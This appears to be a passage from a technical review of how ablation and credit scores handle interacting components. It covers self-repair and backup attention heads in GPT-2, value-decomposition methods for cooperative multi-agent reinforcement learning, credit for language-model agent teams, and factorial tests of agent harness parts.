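If we treat the two groups as two contributors, the backups add 0.30 to the margin when the primary heads are present and 1.02 when they are absent. The interaction is therefore −0.72, which indicates strong redundancy. Leave-one-out scores of 0.28 for the primary heads and 0.30 for the backups make both groups look unimportant. Shapley values would divide the joint loss of 1.30 into 0.64 for the primary heads and 0.66 for the backups, which at least shows that both groups matter.

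In the intact model, the primary heads directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Without the primary heads, the backups' direct contribution rises to 1.68 and the other heads' to 0.39. The backups therefore offset 1.11 of the lost 2.52, and the other heads offset another 1.16.

Part of that second amount comes from heads that had been working against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them, head 7 in layer 10. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which helps the model predict "war". In the names task, it lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer. If the primary heads stop predicting "Mary", this head suppresses it less and so does less harm.

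McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to this head and a similar one. They found that when the primary heads predict a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more but the backups attend to it less. Ablating the primary heads reverses both effects, so the suppressing heads lower the name's logit less and the backups raise it more.

Rushing and Nanda describe two other sources of repair. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the running total by its size. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. They estimate very roughly that this restores 30 percent of a head's direct contribution. Some neurons also partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and this causes a later neuron to subtract $0.7x$, removing the head removes both effects, so the logit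 falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed a way to find backups, which they call conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a primary set $P$ and measures every other component's ablation effect twice, once with $P$ present and once with $P$ removed. If $z_M$ stands for the logits after removing the components in $M$, the score of a candidate $u$ is

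$$\mathcal{E}\bigl(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}\bigr) - \mathcal{E}\bigl(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across all possible next words, weighted by each word's probability in the intact model. A component scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions and above zero if it matters more after the removal.

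Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can miss a backup completely. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let $b$ be the activity of a backup, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 under ablation. The output is

$$\bigl[q + (1-q)\,b\bigr]\,w$$

where $w$ is the push towards the right answer. A second component also has an activity of 1 but has no effect on the output. In the intact model, $q = 1$ and the output is $w$ whatever the value of $b$. Ablating either component changes nothing, and the gradient is zero for both. Any score that uses only a component's own activity, gradient and ablation effect must therefore rate the two equally. Once the primary set is gone, $q = 0$ and the output is $bw$, so ablating the backup now destroys the answer, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing. This is an OR game between the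 primary set and the backup.

They also prove that the change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set, including interactions among many components. The method doesn't separate these interactions, but it requires fewer evaluations of the model. With three primary heads and 141 candidates, it takes 283 evaluations, compared with 567 to measure every pair.

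In the names task, Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores separate the eight known backups from the other 133 candidates. They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best of the standard intact-model scores, a gradient method called AtP*, scored 0.665. Using the effects measured after the removal, without subtracting those measured before it, gave 0.758. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the result fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. Only four of the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest were backups.

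This comparison favours conditional co-ablation because researchers originally identified the backups by removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads without removing anything. On that set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ordinary ablation.

A different intact-model measure, which ranks heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the primary heads, did almost as well in the main test, scoring 0.93. An analyst can therefore sometimes find likely backups without removing the primary set. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores based on each component alone.

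Gong and colleagues tested whether the chosen heads carry out the repair by removing the primary heads and holding the top eight candidates at their original outputs, so the candidates couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 when random heads were held instead, although the random result varied widely.

Nobody has labelled the backups in other models, so the tests on eight other models used a different task and targeted induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In each model, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four heads plus ten random ones. However, AtP* did about as well. Its average ratio was 6.9, compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation,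 though conditional co-ablation did better on five of the eight models. Conditional co-ablation therefore finds important heads in other models, but its large advantage on the names task may not carry over.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components respond to the primary signal all the time, at a fixed rate, and that ablation only reveals this response. They therefore reject the idea, suggested by the word "backup", that a component switches on when another fails.

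They studied four language models that judge whether a statement is true. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, account for just over half of the verdict's strength. Suppose a core neuron has activity $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner. Ahmad and colleagues set the activity to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

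The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its original activity, at $\lambda = 0$ it carries no information about which statement is true, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's activity.

Any ablation sets the neuron to some value, so it corresponds to a dose. If the activity is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement rather than just removing the signal. If the two activities are 1 and −1, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 0 and removes the signal exactly. The same ablation can therefore give a different dose for each neuron and each prompt.

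Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributes to the correct verdict at each dose. Between $\lambda = -1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the contribution of component $r$ roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For one neuron in the Mistral model, the fitted line is about $-0.39 - 0.40\lambda$. The neuron lowers the margin for the correct verdict by 0.79 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$), but by only 0.39 when the core carries no information ($\lambda = 0$). An analyst who saw only these two conditions would conclude that the neuron had repaired 0.40 of the damage, although its effect follows the same line at every dose.

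Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to respond more strongly, with a rank correlation between alignment and slope size of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

They repeated the test on the names task by swapping the outputs of two primary heads between prompts with the names exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

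### Backups or counterweights?

A component that switches on at some threshold should do nothing under a weak intervention, then respond suddenly as the intervention gets stronger. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results at three doses and used them to predict the results at two doses in between, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. They acknowledge that this shows only that the response is smooth, since curves through the same three points predicted the new results better than the straight lines did.

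In Gong and colleagues' own data, the backups also respond gradually, starting well before the primary heads fail completely. They weakened the primary name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell at each level when they ablated a backup. The average loss rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

However, a true backup can also produce a straight line. If the primary signal $q$ in the proof above can take any value between 0 and 1, the backup's effect is $(1-q)w$, which is a straight line with a negative slope, even though the backup contributes nothing in the intact model. A negative slope can mean that a component worked against the answer and now does so less, or that it did little and now helps more. We have to look at the component's contribution in the intact model to tell which.

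By that test, the names task contains both backups and counterweights. The copy-suppression head works against the right answer in the intact model, and removing the primary heads weakens that opposition. The eight backups together help the right answer a little in the intact model and more after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues are right that these responses exist before any ablation, but "released opposition" doesn't describe the backups.

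The two papers also disagree about head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the primary heads, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. The disagreement may come from the methods, since Gong's group set three heads to zero, Ahmad's group swapped the outputs of two, and the groups measured contributions differently.

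Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured the two kinds of repair separately in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (November 2026). When they removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the model repaired 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this, changes in all the other components supplied 0.51, and the final scaling supplied the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure that could include the effect of neurons whose opposition weakened, so it may not all have come from backups.

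Another of their experiments separates the mechanisms more clearly. They hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads but left it visible to every other component. The contribution of copy-suppression heads still rose, while that of backup heads barely changed. The backup heads therefore seem to respond mainly to changes elsewhere in the network, not directly to the missing signal.

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, a family trained on the same data in the same order. After removing a similar amount of direct contribution from each, they held later heads at their original outputs to prevent repair. These are the results, in logits, for the smallest and largest models:

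| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with all heads free to respond | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and copy suppression held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small model repaired all of the damage, and its margin rose slightly. Holding the backups fixed lowered the margin by 0.15, and holding copy suppression fixed as well lowered it by another 0.65. In the large model, the corresponding drops were 0.30 and 0.14. So the small model relied mostly on weaker suppression, while the large one relied more on backups. Results for the sizes in between were irregular, so a single account of self-repair is unlikely to fit every model. The large model also repaired much less overall, although this comparison covers only one task.

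### When additive component scores work

Despite these interactions, additive scores can predict many ablations well. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested this on three image classifiers with 2,306 to 82,944 components. They switched off random sets of 5 or 10 percent of the components, recorded the model's output for a given image, and repeated this at least 50,000 times. They then used linear regression to give each component one score.

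Sums of these scores correlated strongly with the results of new random ablations. They predicted those results better than leave-one-out and gradient scores, including when the new ablations removed a different share of the components. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose components to switch off, which let them correct individual errors and stop a classifier from recognizing a class of images.

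The regression's success depends partly on which ablations were tested. When a random 5 percent of components are missing, any two particular components are both missing only about once in 400 runs. If either of the two is enough without the other, the regression gives each a score of about 5 percent of the loss from removing both. This error hardly affects the regression's average accuracy if the model has thousands of other components, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to remove exactly those two. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, the individual losses add up correctly for random sets of heads but not for the name movers and their backups.

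A later paper, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), uses a linear description of the model to score each component by how strongly it influences later attention heads and neuron layers. It then blocks this influence for one component at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between scores and damage was between 0.72 and 0.96, in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Because components were tested individually, the results don't show whether the scores add up for groups.

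Additive scores are therefore most reliable for ranking components with large separate effects, such as the mathematics heads in Llama, and for predicting what happens when many unrelated components are missing. They are least reliable for small groups of components that do the same job.

### When removing a component changes nothing

Suppose an auditor suspects that a few heads cause a harmful answer, removes them and still gets the same answer. The auditor can infer that the rest of the model can produce the answer, at least on the prompts tested and with the replacement used. But the heads may still have produced the original answer. Removing the three primary name movers lowers the margin by only 11 percent, although their direct contribution is almost as large as the whole margin.

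The auditor should therefore check how much the suspected heads contributed directly in the original run. If a head contributed a lot but removing it did little harm, that is a sign of self-repair. A small direct contribution is weaker evidence that a head is uninvolved, because it can also act by passing information to later components.

The next step is to remove the suspected components and measure the others again, looking for any whose effect has grown. If holding these at their outputs from before the removal weakens the behaviour, they were compensating for the missing components. Removing both sets together shows how much the behaviour depends on the whole group, and removing random groups of the same size provides a baseline.

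This search works better when the list of primary heads is incomplete than when it includes unrelated heads. In the names task, conditional co-ablation still scored 0.94 when Gong and colleagues supplied only one of the three primary heads, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the score to 0.74. A search limited to attention heads will also miss backups elsewhere, such as in the neuron layers.

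The auditor should also try several replacement values, since setting a component to zero can reverse its signal instead of removing it. If the behaviour survives every replacement, if the suspected components contributed little directly, and if no other component's effect has grown, the auditor can reasonably treat the suspected components as irrelevant to that behaviour on those prompts.

Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is less of a problem for finding the main parts of a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Self-repair is more likely to mislead when a component is borderline or when the repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers. In those cases, an auditor who wants to stop the behaviour, and not just explain it, has to deal with the backups too, because removing the suspected components does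 not stop it, however much they contributed.

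## Training agents on a share of a joint reward

Credit scores can also shape a system during training. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act together and receive one joint reward. Each agent needs its own learning signal, so the training method has to determine how much each agent's actions contributed.

Giving every agent the team's reward is simple but noisy, because each agent's reward then also depends on teammates' actions that it may not observe. Training one central learner to control all the agents has a different problem, called the "lazy agent" problem by Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They imagine a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other player's shots lower the team's average result,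 so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

### A game that needs coordination

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, compare training methods on a small game. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and the team receives the reward in the table:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
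| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result requires both agents to play A. If agent 1 switches from B to A, the team gains 20 when agent 2 plays A and loses 12 when agent 2 plays B. The interaction between the two switches is therefore 32, far larger than any single reward in the table.

### Difference rewards and COMA

Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2002, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action:

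$$D_i = r(a_i, a_{-i}) - r(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of the others and $c_i$ the default. This is a leave-one-out score in which the default action stands for absence. If both agents play A and the default is B, each scores 8 − (−12) = 20. The scores sum to 40, although the team earned 8. This doesn't matter for learning, because the second term doesn't depend on $a_i$, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

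Difference rewards require a simulator or a model of the reward, and somebody has to choose the default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with a method called COMA. During training, a network called a critic sees the whole situation and learns to estimate the expected future reward $Q(s, a)$ of joint action $a$ in state $s$. COMA then compares the action an agent took with the average over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by its current policy $\pi_i$:

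$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q(s, (a_i', a_{-i}))$$

Suppose both agents in the game choose at random. When agent 2 plays A, agent 1's average over its three actions is −5.33, so A's advantage is 13.33. When agent 2 plays B or C, the average is −4 and A's advantage is −8. COMA's signal therefore reflects the interaction in each round. But agent 1 has to choose without knowing what agent 2 will do. Averaged over agent 2's choices, A's advantage is −0.89 while B and C each have an advantage of +0.44, so training pushes both agents away from A.

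This follows from a proof in the COMA paper that subtracting the average does not change the expected direction of learning. The subtraction only makes the signal less noisy. The paper also proves convergence to a locally optimal policy. Both agents playing B is such a policy, because the team's reward would fall by 12 if either agent switched to A alone.

Reducing noise can still help a lot. Foerster and colleagues trained agents to control units in battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent could see only its surroundings. In battles with five marines on each side, COMA won 81 percent of games on average, compared with 71 percent for a variant that subtracted the overall expected reward instead and about 60 percent for agents with no central critic. In the hardest scenario, which had two types of unit, they won 47 percent, 39 percent and less than 30 percent, respectively.

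Researchers are still studying the default action. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) addresses tasks in which an agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, so a method can't try every alternative.

### Value decomposition

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method that Sunehag and colleagues proposed, write the team's value as a sum of individual values:

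$$Q(s, a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

Each agent's value, $Q_i$, depends only on what that agent has observed, $o_i$, and on its own action. Training adjusts all the values together so that their sum matches the team's reward. The additive form makes it easy to choose actions, because the agents maximize the sum when each maximizes its own value. With ten agents and ten actions each, there are 10 billion joint actions but only 100 individual values to compare.

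The sum is a good approximation when the reward splits into parts that each depend mainly on one agent. Sunehag and colleagues found that VDN did much better than independent agents or a central learner in a range of two-player maze tasks. It did best when the agents also shared network weights or exchanged information.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the values that such a sum learns. If the agents explore independently and the game lasts one round, the best additive fit is

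$$Q_i(a_i) = E[r \mid a_i] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,E[r]$$

up to constants that cancel between agents. The first term is the average reward when agent $i$ takes that action, and the second is a baseline. Additive decomposition therefore performs a form of counterfactual credit assignment without anyone having designed it to.

In the game above, uniform exploration gives row averages of −5.33 for A and −4 for B and C, with an overall average of −4.44. The best additive fit assigns each agent a value of −3.11 for A and −1.78 for B and C, so A is 1.33 worse than B, as it is under COMA's average advantages. This fit explains only 1.5 percent of the variance. Its estimate for the joint action (A, A) is −6.22, the lowest in the table, although the true value is the highest. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on this game, agent 1 learned to play C and agent 2 to play B, which earns 0.

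The result depends on how often the agents try A. If a teammate plays A with probability $p$, playing A earns $20p - 12$ on average and playing B earns $-12p$, so A is better once $p$ exceeds 3/8. Uniform exploration gives $p = 1/3$, just below the threshold. An additive fit can therefore sustain coordination that the agents have already found but can't lead them to it from random play. This agrees with a more general result in the same analysis of value factorization, that additive training can diverge on arbitrary data but is stable near the best policy if the data comes from the agents' current behaviour.

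### QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents QMIX, which replaces the sum of the agents' values with a more flexible function that can take any form as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. This constraint still lets each agent choose its best action separately.

But monotonicity requires each agent to rank its actions the same way whatever its teammate does. In this game, A is better than B if the teammate plays A and worse if the teammate plays B, so no monotonic function can reproduce the table. In Son and colleagues' test, QMIX estimated about −8 for every pair of actions that included A and about 0 for the rest, so the agents again avoided A. The −8 is the average of one reward of 8 and four of −12.

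Monotonicity alone doesn't require this choice. A monotonic function could assign 8 to (A, A) and −6 to every other joint action, which would lead both agents to play A. Its average squared error is 32, lower than the 35.6 for the pattern QMIX learned. Training probably converged to the worse fit because A's average payoff is low at the start.

QTRAN separates the choice of actions from the prediction of rewards. One network learns the joint value $Q$ without restrictions. The individual values must sum to exactly $Q$ at the joint action the agents prefer, and to at least $Q$ at every other joint action. The preferred joint action must then be the best one, because no other has a larger sum and $Q$ never exceeds the sum.

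In the game, QTRAN's individual values for A, B and C were 3.84, −2.06 and −2.25 for agent 1, and 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29 for agent 2. Both agents correctly choose A, and their values for it sum to the true reward of 8. For (A, B), however, the values sum to 6.13, when the true reward is −12. Over the whole table, the average squared error of these sums is about 117, compared with 51 for always guessing the mean. The additive values that best fit the game are much more accurate than QTRAN's, but they lead the agents to the wrong actions.

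QPLEX, from Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, represents the table exactly by adding a correction to the sum:

$$Q(a) = \sum_i Q_i(a_i) + \sum_i \bigl(\lambda_i(a) - 1\bigr)A_i(a_i), \qquad A_i(a_i) = Q_i(a_i) - \max_{a_i'} Q_i(a_i')$$

The term $A_i$ is zero for agent $i$'s best action and negative for worse ones. The weights $\lambda_i$ must be positive but can depend on the whole team's actions. For example, let each agent's value be 4 for A and 3 for B and C. For (A, B), the sum is 7, and a weight of 20 for agent 2 subtracts 19, giving −12. For (B, B), the sum is 6, and weights of 4 for both agents subtract 3 each, giving 0. The weights represent the interaction, so the individual values only need to identify the best action.

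A method that can represent a game may not learn it efficiently. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that more recent methods often outperform QTRAN. But the limits of simpler methods also appear in larger tasks. Son and colleagues built a predator-prey game in which a team gets a reward of 1 if at least two predators catch the prey together and is penalized if one catches it alone. With a penalty of 0.5, all the methods learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or more, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey.

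### Sharing the reward with Shapley values

*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Shapley values to assign credit to agents. These credits sum to the team's reward, but they split joint effects equally among the agents involved, which can weaken the incentive to cooperate.

If B is the default action in the game above, each agent has a Shapley value of 4 when both play A, while an agent that plays A alone gets −12. If the teammate plays A half the time and B the other half, playing A earns the team −2 on average and playing B earns it −6, so A is the better choice. But an agent's Shapley credit averages −4 for playing A and 0 for playing B, which discourages the better action. The difference reward for playing A averages +4, because each agent receives the full joint effect instead of half.

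Splitting a reward is less of a problem when the shares go to successive actions by one learner, because that learner receives all of them. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) redistributes a final reward over the actions that led to it and proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Measured interactions between agents

In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) tried to measure interactions between agents directly by replacing agents with ones that act at random and comparing the outcomes. In a navigation task where three agents must spread out over three landmarks, the three pairs had synergy scores of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.34. In a predator-prey task, the two predators had a score of −0.87, which Weinberg interprets as destructive interference.

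These figures are weak evidence because each task had only 20 episodes and the agents followed greedy rules with preset skill levels instead of learned policies. In the navigation task, all three agents had negative individual scores, meaning a random replacement would have done better.

The formula is another reason the −0.87 can't be taken as a measurement of interference. It subtracts the two agents' individual scores from the loss caused by replacing both. If those are leave-one-out scores, as the paper first defines them, two agents that need each other get 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and two that duplicate each other get +1, the opposite of the usual signs. If they are Shapley values, which the paper also uses, any team of two scores zero. Still, replacing the first predator with a random one raised the average outcome from 0 to 8.33, so its strategy did hurt the team.

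### SHARP: credit for language-model agents

Credit assignment is harder in teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that QMIX's monotonicity is hard to justify for these teams because a message's effect depends so much on context, and that full Shapley values often take too much computation. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on Shapley values from replayed conversations but reports no experiments.

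*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests a cheaper version called SHARP. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code to complete them. All of them are the same language model with different instructions. Each agent's reward has three parts:

- The whole team receives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
- Each worker receives the change in that result when its contribution is masked. The planner receives a share of its workers' average positive credit.
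- A smaller reward depends on whether the agent used its tools correctly.

SHARP makes eight attempts at each question and reinforces behaviour that earned more than the average for the same role. Although the name refers to Shapley values, the second part of the reward is a leave-one-out score, so two workers that find the same fact both get zero from that part.

Credit is also wrong when answers are marked wrongly. In one example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the planner answered accordingly. With the report masked, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful, which implies that the guess was marked correct, although the worker was right about the history.

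SHARP averaged 32.56 percent on four question-answering benchmarks. The paper reports relative gains of 23.66 percent over the average single-agent baseline and 14.05 percent over the average multi-agent baseline, equal to 6.2 and 4.0 percentage points. The comparison with MATPO, the strongest baseline, is more informative because MATPO trains a similar team on a shared reward without individual credit. SHARP beat it by 1.75 points.

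The effects of crediting the planner and crediting the workers interacted. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, accuracy was 47.0 percent without individual credit, 47.6 percent with credit for the planner only, and 48.0 percent with credit for the workers only. With both, it was 50.8 percent, a gain of 3.8 points, whereas the separate gains add up to 1.6. The test had only 200 questions, so the 2.2-point difference amounts to about four answers.

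Training with individual credit took roughly twice as long per batch (1,345 seconds, up from 684), but the trained team used about 9 percent less text per question. The share of harmful worker calls (those with negative credit) fell from 5.48 to 4.40 percent, and the share of useful calls rose from 11.03 to 12.96 percent. Both changes are small and were measured with the same metric that SHARP was trained to improve.

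About 83 percent of worker calls still had zero credit after training. Some were probably irrelevant, and others may have duplicated useful work. Training can work despite this ambiguity because the credit only has to improve behaviour on average, and it is measured again as the agents change. Someone deciding which workers to remove from a finished system, or which one to blame for a failed run, would need to know why a worker scored zero.

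## Measuring what each agent or module adds to a language-model system

A developer can test whether a finished system needs a particular part by running the system without it. This test is unusually direct in language-model systems because many have only a few parts, such as a planner, a search tool or a reviewing agent, and a developer can switch each one on or off without retraining anything. With five parts, the developer can run all 32 combinations, which statisticians call a full factorial experiment, and calculate every interaction without the assumptions that SPEX and ProxySPEX need.

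Testing every combination of parts is practical only when there are few parts. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, counted 185 settings in the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Even if each had only two values, there would be $2^{185}$ combinations. Simpler comparisons often change too much at once. Baltes and Treude reviewed 226 published experiments that compared harnesses, the software around a model that manages its tools and instructions. In 141 of them, at least one comparison changed the model or the tasks along with the harness, and 35 never changed the harness alone.

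### Thirty-two versions of one agent

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all the combinations of five common parts. Each part is a block of text in the model's instructions:

- Planning asks the model to plan before each action.
- Tools describes commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- Memory asks the model to keep track of the facts it has found.
- Structured reasoning gives it a fixed format for each step.
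- Reflection asks it to judge its progress after each result.

Liu tested the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. Answers on HotpotQA, the multi-article question set also used to test SPEX, are scored from 0 to 1 by how many words they share with the correct answer. Answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are scored by accuracy. Liu then repeated 16 of the combinations on HotpotQA with ten random seeds.

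On HotpotQA, the agent with tools alone averaged 0.233 over the ten seeds, and the agent with all five parts averaged 0.177. On GSM8K, the best set was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which scored 0.43, while all five parts scored 0.24. Planning caused most of that drop, since the other four parts scored 0.42 without it. Planning's leave-one-out score is −0.18, but its Shapley value is only −0.057 because planning does less harm in smaller combinations.

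Whether a part helps can also depend on the model. In single runs on HotpotQA, adding reflection to a tools-only system lowered an 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a 70B model's score from 0.369 to 0.441. The 8B model's score also dropped over ten seeds, but only by 0.040. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, tools alone and all five parts scored almost the same (0.396 and 0.398). Liu suggests that more capable models are harmed less by unnecessary parts, but the models differ in more than size, and only the 8B results on HotpotQA come from several seeds.

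### Two findings that seem to conflict

Liu fitted an additive model, with one coefficient per part, to the 8B agent's 32 HotpotQA scores. The model explains 91.6 percent of the variance. Adding a term for every pair raises this to 93.7 percent but worsens predictions for left-out combinations, lowering their R² from 0.872 to 0.748. Liu concludes that developers can assess each part independently.

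Liu also tested for diminishing returns by comparing what a part adds to a small combination with what it adds to a larger one that includes all of the smaller one's parts. In 183 of 325 comparisons, the part added more to the larger combination, which violates diminishing returns. In 18 of the 20 largest violations, a part that hurt the smaller combination helped the larger one. Liu concludes that no single ranking of the parts can be reliable in general.

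Both results can hold because the 91.6 percent comes mostly from one part, the tools. The average score is 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them, and this difference alone accounts for 86 percent of the variance in Liu's published scores. Some of the difference arises because the tools block contains the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it lacked the proper way to give one. Few developers would consider building such an agent, so in practice they would choose among the 16 combinations that include tools. For those 16, the best additive fit explains only about 37 percent of the variance.

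But some of what it leaves unexplained is noise, and so are many of the violations. In a perfectly additive system, every comparison would be a tie, so random errors would produce a violation about half the time. Liu found violations in 56 percent of comparisons, with a 95 percent interval of 43 to 66 percent, which includes one half. Liu acknowledges this and relies instead on the ratio between the two gains. The median ratio is 0.52, but diminishing returns would require at least 1. Noise also lowers this median, because small gains measured with error often have opposite signs, which makes their ratio negative.

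The noise is large. The score of a single combination had a standard deviation of about 0.04 between seeds. Each comparison combines four scores, so its standard error is about 0.08 if their errors are independent. Only 17 of the 183 violations were larger than 0.10.

One of the largest reversals in the single run disappeared over ten seeds. In the single run, reflection lowered the score by 0.072 when added to tools, but raised it by 0.107 when added to tools, planning and structured reasoning. Over ten seeds, it lowered the score in both cases, by 0.040 and 0.011. The synergy between structured reasoning and reflection, measured with tools present, also shrank from 0.126 to 0.045. Some interaction may remain, but it is smaller than the single run suggested.

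Liu also argues that developers can't find the best set of parts by adding one at a time. Liu says that on GSM8K such a search would stop at tools because every addition lowers accuracy, but the paper's results contradict this. Tools alone scored 0.22, adding reflection raised accuracy to 0.33, and adding structured reasoning raised it to 0.43, the best result of all.

The wording of the prompts also adds uncertainty. When Liu paraphrased the five blocks, tools alone still beat all five together in each version, but the rankings of six combinations correlated only weakly between versions (0.14 to 0.49). The order of the blocks also mattered, which a value function $v(S)$ can't represent because it depends only on which blocks are present.

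### Overlapping tools in a stronger agent

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran a smaller factorial experiment with a more capable model, GPT-5.2. The agent translated 400 theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. It had up to three aids: error messages from Lean's compiler, a search for existing definitions, and first drafts from a specialized model. The table gives the percentage of faithful translations, as judged by two language models:

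| Other aids | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Drafts | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| Search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| Drafts and search | 36.00 | 60.50 |

Search adds 13 points on its own but less than one once the agent has compiler feedback, probably because the error messages already contain most of what the agent would look up. Drafts help without feedback and seem to hurt slightly with it, though the 2.5-point difference could be chance.

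An additive fit to these eight results explains 96 percent of the variance, again because one part matters far more than the others. Search has a Shapley value of 7 points, but removing it from the full agent lowers the score by only 1.75 points.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports parts that work less well together. A second AI agent automatically improved a coding agent's tools, memory and other parts. On 30 hard tasks, the improved memory alone beat Codex, a harness designed by people, but the full set of improvements scored 53.3 percent to Codex's 56.7, a difference of one task. Over all 89 tasks, the full set beat Codex by about five percentage points.

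With more parts, experimenters can save money by running a well-chosen half of the combinations. Baltes and Treude plan to test five extensions of a coding agent with 16 of the 32 combinations. Such a design might include only the combinations with an odd number of parts. Experimenters can then estimate the average effect of each part and the interaction of each pair, if groups of three or more don't interact. If they do, the estimate for each pair's interaction also includes the interaction among the other three parts.

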